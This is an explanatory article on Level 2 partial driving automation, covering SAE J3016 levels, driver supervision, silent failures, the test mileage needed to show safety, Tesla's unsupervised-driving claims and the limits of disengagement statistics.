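# Reliability and driver supervision in partial driving automation

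## What partial driving automation does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation is a car feature that steers and controls speed continuously while a human driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Engineers also call it Level 2, after the 0-to-5 scale that SAE International, a vehicle-industry standards body, publishes as J3016. The simplest versions combine two older features: adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, and lane centring. The most capable versions also turn at junctions and stop at red lights. In July 2026, China's industry ministry said that 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles (presumably new ones) had the feature, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

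A Level 2 car may finish almost every trip without a serious error and still be far too dangerous to drive unsupervised, because serious crashes are rare even when people do all the driving. Its safety depends on how often the automation errs and how often the driver catches the error in time.

### One drive home

Suppose a woman drives home from work in a car with a city-street system. She drives out of the car park herself, then switches the system on. The car stops at two red lights, waits for a pedestrian, joins the highway, overtakes a lorry and takes the right exit. Near her house, a hedge half hides a stop sign. The software does not recognise the sign, so the car holds its speed and gives no warning. She sees the sign, brakes hard and stops with the bonnet over the line.

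SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the person using a Level 2 feature as the driver "at all times". This is as true on a highway, with the car steering and the driver's hands idle, as it is in a car park. The driver decides when to switch the feature on and off, supervises it, does whatever part of the driving it does not do, and takes over the whole task as soon as necessary. The driver is therefore responsible for responding to a stop sign even while the feature is on.

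These are technical roles, and SAE International says they do not determine legal ones. Philip Koopman observes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that, in practice, people often presume the supervising driver is to blame for a crash. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of how the industry uses that presumption, would limit it. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), he holds the supervising driver responsible for safety unless the vehicle does something dangerous that no reasonable driver could have corrected. Under that rule, the driver would probably be responsible if the car ran a half-hidden stop sign, and the maker if it swerved suddenly at speed.

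### The driving task and its limits

The SAE levels are based on the *dynamic driving task*, which covers everything a driver does in real time to move a car through traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and the route.

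Watching and responding together are called *object and event detection and response*, and a Level 2 feature does only part of this work. It has to detect another car to follow it, for example, but there are events that it cannot recognise or respond to, and SAE International expects the driver to "complete" the task. Nobody can give the driver a full list of the events that the software will miss, so completing the task means doing all of the watching.

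The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the feature, such as types of road, speeds, weather, light and the presence of lane markings. The feature works as designed only when all of these conditions hold at once. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must prevent their own use outside this domain. The definition of Level 2 doesn't require this, so the driver may have to judge the conditions as well as the traffic. Koopman thinks this is unreasonable. For example, a driver has no obvious way to know how faded lane markings must be before a camera can't detect them, or when the car has just passed that point. He wants every Level 2 system to enforce its own limits. Some makers do this in part by restricting the feature to a map of approved roads, which accounts for the road type but not for fog or worn paint.

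### Levels 2, 3 and 4

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In SAE International's usage, supervising means both monitoring how the feature performs and acting when it does something wrong.

At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must stay ready to take over when the system issues a *request to intervene*. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained that a Level 3 car realistically has to manage every urgent situation itself before it hands over control, because a person who is reading can't take over in an emergency.

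At Level 4 the system also responds when it fails or reaches the limits of its domain. If nobody takes over, it brings the car to a stable stop, which the standard calls a *minimal risk condition*, so the person may sleep.

The border between Levels 2 and 3 is less clear than the scale suggests. A Level 3 user must respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, even without an alert. SAE International does not count this as monitoring, since a person can react to a fire alarm without having watched it. Koopman reads the same duty as a requirement to be ready without notice, and he groups Level 3 with the supervised modes. The text of the standard contradicts him on the word "monitoring", but he has a point that Level 3 gives the user less freedom than "automated driving" implies.

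The 2021 edition called Level 2 "partial driving automation", and that name is still widely used. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) introduced plainer descriptions of the levels in September 2026. Level 2 is now "driver support for steering AND speed", with continual supervision and intervention when needed. SAE International says these descriptions are not the definitions.

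### Why a higher level does not mean a better driver

The levels describe who is supposed to do what under the system's design, not how skilled the system is. A driver who looks at a phone while a Level 2 feature is running is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. A user who falls asleep at Level 3 is still officially required to be ready to take over.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level of automation. SAE International states in the 2021 edition of its standard that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish that level, because it expresses the manufacturer's design intention. A prototype robotaxi with a trained safety driver on board is therefore a Level 4 vehicle under test, even though the safety driver does much the same job as a driver supervising partial automation. A higher level does not mean a better system, and the standard does not certify that any system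 is safe.

A car therefore leaves Level 2 when its maker relieves the driver of the duty to watch the road and designs the system to work without that supervision. Better software alone does not change the level. A car that missed one stop sign in a million instead of one in a hundred would still be Level 2 if the maker said that the driver must watch. Koopman sees a temptation to keep the Level 2 label on a very capable car that may be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, because the label leaves the blame with the human and many American state laws on automated vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards. Wendling defends the sharp line because users need to know whether they must watch the road. She also pointed out that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and probably a public challenge from its competitors.

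The informal label "Level 2+" blurs this line. Koopman uses it, noting that it is informal, for systems that do more than follow a lane, such as those that make turns or stop at traffic lights. The label is harmless as a description of abilities. The driver's duty to watch is the same as at Level 2, but the plus sign suggests that the system is partway to Level 3 and that the driver may watch a little less. Wendling rejected intermediate levels: "There are no in-betweens!" Chinese marketing went further than "2+", with slogans such as "L2.9 smart driving". City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* predicts that such slogans will lose their force under a mandatory Level 2 standard that takes effect in January 2027.

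### Hands-on, hands-free, highway and city

Level 2 systems differ in what they require of the driver and where they work. A hands-on system requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel, and checks by sensing touch or small turning forces. A hands-free system does not require this and instead uses a camera to track the driver's face or eyes. Some systems work only on highways, while others also work on city streets.

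| System, late 2026 | Hands | Roads | Main check on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Free | Approved stretches of divided highway | Camera facing the driver |
| GM Super Cruise | Free | Mapped roads, chiefly highways | Camera facing the driver |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised), sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving | May leave the wheel while the driver appears attentive | City streets and highways | Cabin camera, with the wheel as a backup |
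| Huawei Qiankun ADS (China) | On the wheel | City streets and highways | Wheel sensing and cabin camera |

In all four, the driver must watch the road the whole time. The term "hands-free" is easily misunderstood, because it means only that drivers can take their hands off the wheel. When an interviewer assumed that a Super Cruise driver was on standby, as in a Level 3 system, Wendling corrected him, saying that Super Cruise is Level 2 and does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. It therefore uses a camera to enforce attention, Wendling said, and turns itself off if the driver stops watching the road.

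The type of road matters more than whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. A divided highway has no oncoming traffic, no stop signs and hardly any pedestrians, so there are fewer things the software might miss. City streets have more, and there is often less time to react. Koopman argued in 2021 that an untrained driver cannot reasonably supervise a car that makes turns at intersections, and that such a car should be classed with test vehicles, which need professional safety drivers. Tesla and several Chinese manufacturers now sell such cars to the public. Their commercial success does not refute his argument, because sales figures don't measure how well ordinary people supervise the cars.

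### Announced handovers and silent failures

A driver may have to take over because the car alerts them, or because it has made a mistake without alerting them. In an *announced handover*, the system detects that it cannot continue and alerts the driver, but below Level 3 the alert need not come in advance. In one of SAE International's examples, the camera for a steering feature fails, and the car displays a malfunction message at the same moment as the feature switches off, so the driver must steer at once.

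A *silent failure* is an error that the system neither detects nor announces. Missing the half-hidden stop sign was one. The system could not warn the driver because the software's output included no sign. A Level 2 system can run a stop sign in this way without malfunctioning. SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, and it expressly excludes temporary lapses by a driver-support feature that are caused by its design limits.

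By a rough calculation, such an error can leave the driver very little time to respond. At 30 miles per hour a car covers about 13 metres a second. It needs some 30 metres to stop with gentle braking (3 metres per second squared) and about 13 with hard braking (7 metres per second squared). A driver who trusts the car will expect it to start slowing 30 metres before the line. The driver has nothing odd to notice until it fails to do so, and by then only 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, remain before even hard braking would be too late to stop at the line. In that time the driver must notice the failure, decide to brake and move a foot to the pedal. Koopman says people respond in a fraction of a second at best, and take far longer when the situation requires some thought. A driver who reads the road independently, without waiting to see what the car does, has several more seconds.

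A crash in China in October 2025 shows the same pattern at expressway speed. City News Service reports that a Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted-driving mode failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane, and ran into the back of it, killing three members of one family. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 kilometres per hour to travel about 360 metres. The official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. That is a fair account of the driver's part, but the crash also depended on the car's failure to detect a stationary trailer.

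Koopman also distinguishes *limitations* from *misbehaviours*. A limitation is a boundary that the driver understands and can comfortably handle. For example, if a car never reacts to traffic lights, its driver soon learns to handle them. A misbehaviour, such as a sudden swerve, is something even an expert may be unable to correct, and Koopman would treat it as a design defect. Some cases fall between the two. A system might recognise vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, and few owners would work that out. Koopman concludes that a car that stops at most lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none. One objection is that the first car will also stop at some red lights that a tired driver would have run. Working out which effect is larger requires data on how often the car misses a light and how often the driver then fails to step in.

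### Words for counting

A *disengagement* occurs when the driver or the system switches off the automation. Disengagements are easy to log but hard to interpret. A driver may switch the system off to stop for coffee, when nothing has gone wrong. Another driver who presses the accelerator to get the car out of a cyclist's way may have corrected a real error without switching anything off. UN Regulation 171, the international rule for Level 2 systems, uses "driver disengagement" in a different sense, to mean the driver's *inattention*, which is the clearer word.

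A *critical intervention* is a correction the driver makes when a crash or a dangerous violation would otherwise be likely. Counting these interventions comes closer to measuring what matters for safety, but it requires judging what the car would have done without the correction, such as whether it would have braked half a second later. Makers and testers use different criteria, and some do not state theirs. When Tesla announced version 15 of FSD (Supervised) in November 2026, it claimed a 25-fold improvement in the critical intervention rate without defining the term.

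The *miss rate* is the share of critical failures that the driver does not correct in time. A count of interventions leaves these cases out, since an intervention is by definition a failure that somebody caught. With the miss rate included, the relation is simple:

uncaught failures per mile = critical failures per mile × miss rate

If the automation fails critically once in 10,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in 100, an uncaught failure occurs once in a million miles. If better software reduces critical failures to one in 100,000 miles, uncaught failures fall to one in 10 million miles, as long as the driver still misses only one in 100. But if the driver starts missing one in ten because there is so little left to correct, uncaught failures return to one in a million miles.

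## How reliable a car must be before nobody supervises it

When nobody supervises a car, nobody catches its critical failures, so those failures must be about as rare as the crashes of whichever human driver people want the car to match.

### How often people crash

In 2024, Americans drove about 3,294 billion miles and 39,254 people died in crashes, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 for 2025. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, as reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The rate for all of 2026 will probably be higher, because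 the second half of the year tends to be worse. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

Injuries are far more common, at 74 people per 100 million miles in 2024, or one every 1.4 million miles. The benchmark also depends on whether it counts crashes or the cars in them. A company with a fleet counts the crashes its own cars are in. Because a single crash can involve two cars, the average car is in more crashes per mile than the total number of crashes divided by the total miles driven. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, counts both crashes and the vehicles involved. Dividing the 2024 mileage by these counts gives the following distances.

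| Type of crash, US, 2024 | Crashes | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 59 million |
| Non-fatal injury | 1.68 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| All police-reported | 6.18 million | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| All, including unreported (National Safety Council estimate) | 13.1 million | 251,000 | 141,000 |

Tesla publishes the benchmark in circulation for crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or another restraint. In October 2026 the company put the average American driver at one such "major collision" per 660,164 miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that this figure is based on nearly 5 million major collisions over some 3.3 trillion miles. That collision count looks high compared with the nearest official one. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024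 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) gives 2.88 million police-reported crashes in which a passenger vehicle needed towing or somebody outside the vehicles was hurt or killed, which is one per 1.14 million miles. The definitions differ, since some cars with deployed airbags drive away and some towed cars have none deployed. Tesla may also be counting vehicles rather than crashes. At the usual 1.8 vehicles per crash, the official number would be about 5.1 million. The calculations below use 660,164 miles, but that figure is uncertain, and if the true distance is longer, they are too lenient.

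### Which driver to match

The obvious target is to beat the average driver, which would reduce deaths, other things being equal, but that average combines very different places, people and cars. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 run from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a car that only matched the national rate could make Rhode Island's roads more dangerous. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that Tesla describes the vehicles in its US average as more than 12 years old. By Tesla's count, Teslas driven by hand with the active safety features on go about 2.03 million miles between major collisions. To match them, an automated car would need to go about three times as far between major collisions as the 660,164-mile benchmark.

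The average also includes drunk drivers. Many people would refuse to ride with a drunk driver, so they may not accept a machine that is only slightly better than a mixture of drunk and sober drivers. Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for 30 percent of American road deaths in 2024. Without those deaths, the rate falls from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles, or one death in about 120 million miles. This is only a rough measure of sober driving, because it still includes the miles the drunk drivers covered, which nobody knows. A sober *and attentive* driver would do better still, but subtracting the deaths linked to each further cause would count some deaths twice. Speeding was a factor in 29 percent of deaths, and many of those drivers were also drunk.

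Cars could meet both of these targets while making some people safer and others less safe. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 38 percent of road deaths in 2024, up from 20 percent in 1996. If automated cars halved deaths inside vehicles but raised all other road deaths by a fifth, total deaths would fall by 23 percent, but pedestrians would have good reason to object. A third target therefore requires that no group of road users be worse off. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, trace a related idea to the ethicists Nyholm and Smids, who proposed in 2016 that designers share risk equitably among road users. They also cite Lin's point that ordinary design choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, already distribute that risk.

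We cannot choose among these targets by calculation. In 2019, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND, an American research institute, for help with ways to establish acceptable safety and with finding out which of them appealed to which groups. RAND wrote *Safe Enough* in response. The average driver seems to me too weak a target, because the product takes over from sober, attentive owners as well as bad ones. The rule against harming any group is the hardest to object to, but testing whether a car meets it is also far more difficult than testing for the other targets.

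### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car has the same chance R of failing in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn) when R is small.

A tester wants to rule out a failure rate of R or worse. A car that bad would finish n clean miles with a probability of e^(−Rn) at most. The tester keeps driving until that probability has fallen to 1 − C, where C is the confidence required:

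e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the distance:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the car has to drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at the benchmark rate. A car that fails at exactly the benchmark rate would pass this test by luck one time in twenty. The 95 percent does not mean that a car which passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

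Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report of 2016, applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles:

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Their formula looks different because R stands for reliability, the chance of driving a mile without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to complete the test. The test gets longer as people drive more safely, from 272 million miles at the 2025 rate to 294 million at the rate for early 2026.

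Ruling out a worse rate takes much less driving for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. The same formula gives about 2 million miles for Tesla's major-collision benchmark. It takes more driving for rarer events such as pedestrian deaths, which occur once in about 465 million miles. Ruling out a worse rate for pedestrian deaths alone takes 1.4 billion miles without one. For cyclist deaths, the distance is about 9 billion miles.

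All of these distances are minimums, because they assume a test without failures. Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for tests with failures, under which a single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A test without failures also doesn't establish the car's actual death rate. To estimate that rate to within 20 percent, a tester has to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96, and this takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

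Proving that a car is safer than human drivers is no easier. Suppose its true death rate is 20 percent below theirs. After 5 billion miles, a test at 95 percent confidence has an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the true improvement is 5 percent. Kalra and Paddock point out that regulators could ask for less by requiring only that the car be no more than slightly worse than human drivers. Their calculation treats the human death rate as fixed and known, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen again.

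Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car safe before release through test driving alone. They assumed fleets of a hundred cars, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since outgrown that. It reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Evidence on the more common outcomes has come first, roughly as Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic predicts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human benchmarks and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, insurance claims for bodily injury were 92 percent below those of the overall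 driving population and 90 percent below those of drivers in the newest cars. Deaths are too rare for similar findings over such distances. Waymo collected its miles after it had begun to operate without drivers, so they don't refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about what a company can prove before release.

### What an update does to the count

The formula assumes R is constant over the whole distance. A software update changes R, and miles driven before the update are evidence about software the cars no longer run.

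If the new version behaves like the old one in most situations and does at least as well on a large set of known hard cases, an engineer can reasonably count some of the miles driven on the old version as evidence for the new one. How much is a matter of judgement, because the failures that matter are rare and a new version may introduce one that nobody thought to test for. The more thoroughly a company has rebuilt its software, the less it can rely on the old version's record. Tesla, for example, announced version 15 of FSD (Supervised) as an upgrade to every part of its driving network.

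The cautious course is to restart the mile count from zero. Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove roughly 15 to 30 million miles a month in early 2026. At that rate, 275 million miles would take between nine months and a year and a half. Freezing the software for that long to get a clean count would leave known faults unrepaired. A new computer, camera or city raises the same difficulty, because each can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same.

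### How much a supervisor may miss

A car can be much less reliable when a driver supervises it than when nobody does. If every critical failure the driver misses ends in a crash, the car's crash rate is its critical failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures the driver misses. For a hypothetical car that fails critically once in 5,000 miles to match Tesla's benchmark of one major collision per 660,164 miles, the driver can miss at most 5,000 / 660,164, or about 0.76 percent, of the failures.

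| Miles per critical failure | Highest miss rate that still matches the benchmark | Crash rate with nobody supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.76% (1 in 132) | 132 times the benchmark |
| 50,000 | 7.6% (1 in 13) | 13 times the benchmark |
| 660,164 | 100% | Equal to the benchmark |

The software improves tenfold from the first row to the second, but a tenfold rise in the driver's miss rate cancels the improvement. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct the first car about every five months and the second about every four years. The driver would probably be less alert in the second car, although the tenfold rise in the miss rate is an assumption of the example and not a measurement.

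In the model, a driver who catches 99 of every 100 failures prevents 99 of every 100 crashes, so the same car without that driver crashes a hundred times as often. This holds even if the supervised car is safer than the average human driver. A low crash rate under supervision can come from good software or good supervision, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Several of the model's assumptions are crude, some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The most pessimistic is that every missed failure causes a major collision. When a car runs a stop sign, the junction is usually empty. If only one missed failure in ten led to a major collision, the driver of the first car could miss 7.6 percent of failures instead of 0.76 percent. The share that leads to major collisions depends on which failures a maker counts as critical, so a permissible miss rate means little without that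 definition.

However, the model leaves out crashes that don't involve a missed failure. Other drivers sometimes cause crashes, and so do supervisors who brake or steer when they shouldn't. The human benchmark includes crashes in which the other driver was at fault. If the omitted crashes used up half of the 660,164-mile allowance, the permissible miss rate would halve to 0.38 percent.

The two rates must also describe the same failures on the same roads. Suppose drivers catch nearly all slow, visible mistakes, such as drifting toward the wrong lane, but very few sudden swerves. A miss rate from a study of drifting would then be far too low for a car whose remaining failures are mostly swerves. Software improvements can produce such a car if they remove the slow, visible mistakes first.

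### Why hundreds of faultless trips prove little

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a favourable account of systems like Tesla's, that the car completes most journeys without driver intervention. Many owners would agree, and there is no need to doubt them. Even the first car in the table above completes 99.8 percent of ten-mile trips without a critical failure, although it would crash 132 times as often as the average driver if nobody supervised it.

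If the owner of a car that averages one critical failure every 5,000 miles makes 300 ten-mile trips, the chance of no critical failure over those 3,000 miles is e^(−3,000/5,000), or 55 percent. The chance is 94 percent for a car that fails once in 50,000 miles and 99.5 percent for a car as reliable as the benchmark driver. Each of the three owners is therefore more likely than not to report a perfect record. By the formula for clean miles, 3,000 miles without a failure rule out only a failure rate worse than about one per 1,000 miles. Ruling out a rate worse than one per 660,164 miles would take almost 200,000 faultless ten-mile trips, or more than 500 years at one trip a day.

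Adding up owners' stories doesn't help much in judging reliability. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that Tesla has about 1.7 million paying FSD customers. If each of them made 300 trips in a car that failed every 5,000 miles, more than 900,000 could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong. Drive Tesla Canada reports that early in 2026 Tesla's customers were driving over 20 million miles a day with the system. At the same hypothetical rate, they would have 4,000 critical failures every day.

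Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, made a similar point when version 15 came out. He claimed it was 25 times safer than version 14 but said the difference was hard to notice on a single drive and only showed up over millions of miles. If owners can't notice an improvement that large, they also can't judge from their own drives whether the car is ready to drive alone.

### Tesla's thresholds and dates

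Tesla has given both a distance and a date for the end of supervision. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the fleet would need to drive 10 billion miles, after earlier indicating that 6 billion would be enough. At the pace Drive Tesla Canada reported, the fleet's total would have risen from 8.2 billion miles early in 2026 to 10 billion by the end of June. Tesla did not remove the requirement to supervise at that point.

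Tesla's figure of ten billion miles is not comparable to Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 and 11 billion, although it falls between them. Their figures assume that one unchanging system drives all the miles and that every death on its record counts. Tesla's customers accumulated their miles across many software versions and more than one generation of computer, and they prevented an unknown number of crashes that such a calculation would have to include. To use those miles as evidence about unsupervised driving, Tesla would have to work out what the car would have done without each intervention. The miles may be very useful for training the software, but reaching a round number of them does not establish any particular failure rate.

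Tesla's target date for unsupervised driving also slipped by about two quarters in six months. In April 2026 Musk told investors that customers would "probably" get it in the fourth quarter of that year. On the October call Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said that the first customers' cars could join the company's robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. The target arguably narrowed too, because letting some cars work as robotaxis is a smaller promise than letting every owner look away from the road.

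Musk has dropped the promise for older cars. Teslarati reports that in April 2026 he admitted that cars with Hardware 3, an earlier Tesla computer, would never run Full Self-Driving (FSD) unsupervised, although some of their owners had paid for the software upfront. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said that Hardware 3 had about an eighth of its successor's effective memory bandwidth, instead of the third Tesla had planned, and blamed a hardware bug in another company's chip design. He agreed to let those owners transfer FSD to a newer car at a discount, but gave no amount or start date. Version 15 had reached only an early group of customers with newer cars, and Tesla still required all of them to watch the road at all times.

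## Measuring how often the system needs its driver

A supervised car's crash record doesn't distinguish good software from good supervision, because it leaves out every crash that the driver prevented. To estimate how many there were, somebody has to count the driver's corrections and judge how many of them prevented a crash.

### Counting disengagements

California has the longest-running public count of driver takeovers. Since 2014 it has required companies testing automated vehicles to report each time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the year to November 2025. The reports exclude systems below Level 3, so they don't cover Tesla owners using FSD (Supervised). They also exclude driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs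 to run a public service. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated the distances for three companies.

| Company, California tests, 2025 | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars went three times as far as Waymo's between disengagements. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since at Waymo's rate Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements instead of 20. But the gap doesn't show that Zoox's software was better, because the companies may have tested on different streets, told their safety drivers to take over at different moments, or disagreed about which takeovers to report. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy" statistic because different teams report different things. Waymo objected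 to the measure in 2020, saying that it gave no relevant insight into what its system could do (Claims Journal, 2020). In the same set of reports, Apple's average had risen from one mile per disengagement to 118 while the company cut its test mileage significantly. Better software or easier roads could explain the increase.

The count also creates a bad incentive. A company can improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the test more dangerous.

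The California DMV says it did not design the reports to compare companies, and in February 2026 it proposed replacing them. One of the proposed measures is hard braking, defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. A computer can apply this definition identically to every car, but it would count a car that brakes correctly for a child and miss one that drifts smoothly into oncoming traffic.

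### Deciding which corrections were critical

The most detailed public count for Tesla's customers comes from volunteers, who log problems on the car's touchscreen as they drive. Weekly recognition for the top contributors makes this a friendly competition (Fortune, July 2025). The FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if the driver acted to avoid an accident, running a red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road, or another unsafe action. It classes being in the wrong lane as non-critical. The tracker's "critical disengagement" is therefore close to a critical intervention, although a volunteer decides what was unsafe.

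Fortune put version 13.2.9 at roughly 340 miles per critical disengagement. A year later, Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post based on data from 387 of the tracker's volunteers, put version 14 at about 1,950 miles. Electrek also reported a couple of thousand miles. The software very probably improved a good deal between the two versions, but the size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons.

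The mix of roads can change the average distance between critical interventions even when the software stays the same. If the software needs one every 200 miles in the city and every 2,000 miles on the highway, volunteers who split their miles equally between the two would report one every 364 miles. Volunteers who drove 90% of their miles on highways would report one every 1,053 miles. When Musk praised the software's "exponential" improvement in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the tracker's city-only figure was just 40 miles, up from 21. The overall trend also combined highway miles from before and after Tesla replaced its hand-written highway code with a neural network.

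Small samples are another problem. Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure fell steeply once Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth considered whether new users had lowered the average, whether the software had become worse, or whether the early peak had rested on too few drives. Excluding volunteers with under 50 miles hardly changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement, and seventeen volunteers with usable data on versions 13 and 14 did slightly better on version 14. Roth therefore attributed the fall to the small early sample, since a single critical event can halve such a figure. This probably explains most of the fall, but the tests of the other two explanations are weak. Someone with 50 miles is hardly an experienced user, and comparing version 13 with version 14 can't detect a decline within version 14.

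The count also depends on the driver's habits. A nervous newcomer may brake for an error that the car was about to correct. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* reports that in May 2026 Tesla began showing drivers the miles since their last intervention. This may have led drivers to intervene less, because someone 900 miles into a streak has a reason to wait another second. A driver who doesn't notice that the car has run a stop sign logs nothing, so the reported rate can improve because people watch less carefully.

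Even a perfect count of drivers' corrections would not show how many prevented a crash. Roth compares the 1,950 miles between critical disengagements with a rate of one major crash per 5.3 million miles from Tesla's safety data, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. Most of these failures would not have ended in a major crash even if nobody had reacted, so the ratio does not mean that drivers miss one critical failure in 2,700. If one in 100 would have ended in one, drivers miss about one in 27 of those that would. The miss rate therefore depends almost entirely on the share of failures that would have led to a major crash, which the tracker does not record. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because the volunteers are not typical of all owners and other drivers cause some of the crashes.

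### Replaying an intervention without the driver

Engineers can estimate that number by *counterfactual replay*, a simulation of what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. They rebuild the scene from the car's recording of the seconds around the intervention, including the road, the other vehicles and the car's speed. Then they remove the driver's braking or steering and let the same version of the software continue. Other road users would have reacted too, so the simulation needs a model of their behavior. Engineers run the scene many times with small changes to estimate the probability of a crash.

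Replaying interventions can measure both near misses and trivial corrections in expected crashes, which a simple count can't do. For example, when a driver brakes for a half-hidden stop sign, a replay of the recorded scene may show that the car would have crossed an empty junction unharmed. With typical cross-traffic added, it might crash in two runs out of 100. A thousand such interventions would then count as 20 expected crashes, while a thousand corrections of a wrong turn might count as almost none.

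Replay has weaknesses too. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the simulator has to generate the images its cameras would have recorded. If the modelled drivers brake more skilfully than real ones, the replay will contain too few crashes. The manufacturer usually holds the recordings, the driving software and the simulator, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Because replay starts from interventions, it will also miss dangerous errors that neither the driver nor the car flagged.

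NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the data needed for this measurement. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it demands a timeline of each crash under review, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation and showing what the software perceived, planned and told the driver, and what the driver did. NHTSA also asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. This is the opposite counterfactual, because it keeps the software's error and assumes an attentive driver.

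Published results are much more limited. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes one case in which Tesla assessed whether an update to its detection of poor visibility would have made a difference in nine crashes. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them. The update could have affected a crash without preventing it, and Tesla was judging its own work. The assessment also covered only crashes that happened, so it gives no estimate of how many crashes drivers prevented.

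### Independent road tests

An outside tester can keep the route the same, define critical errors in advance, and put the same trained person in every car. This removes much of the variation between volunteers. It also lets the tester record mistakes that needed no correction, such as driving too fast on an empty road.

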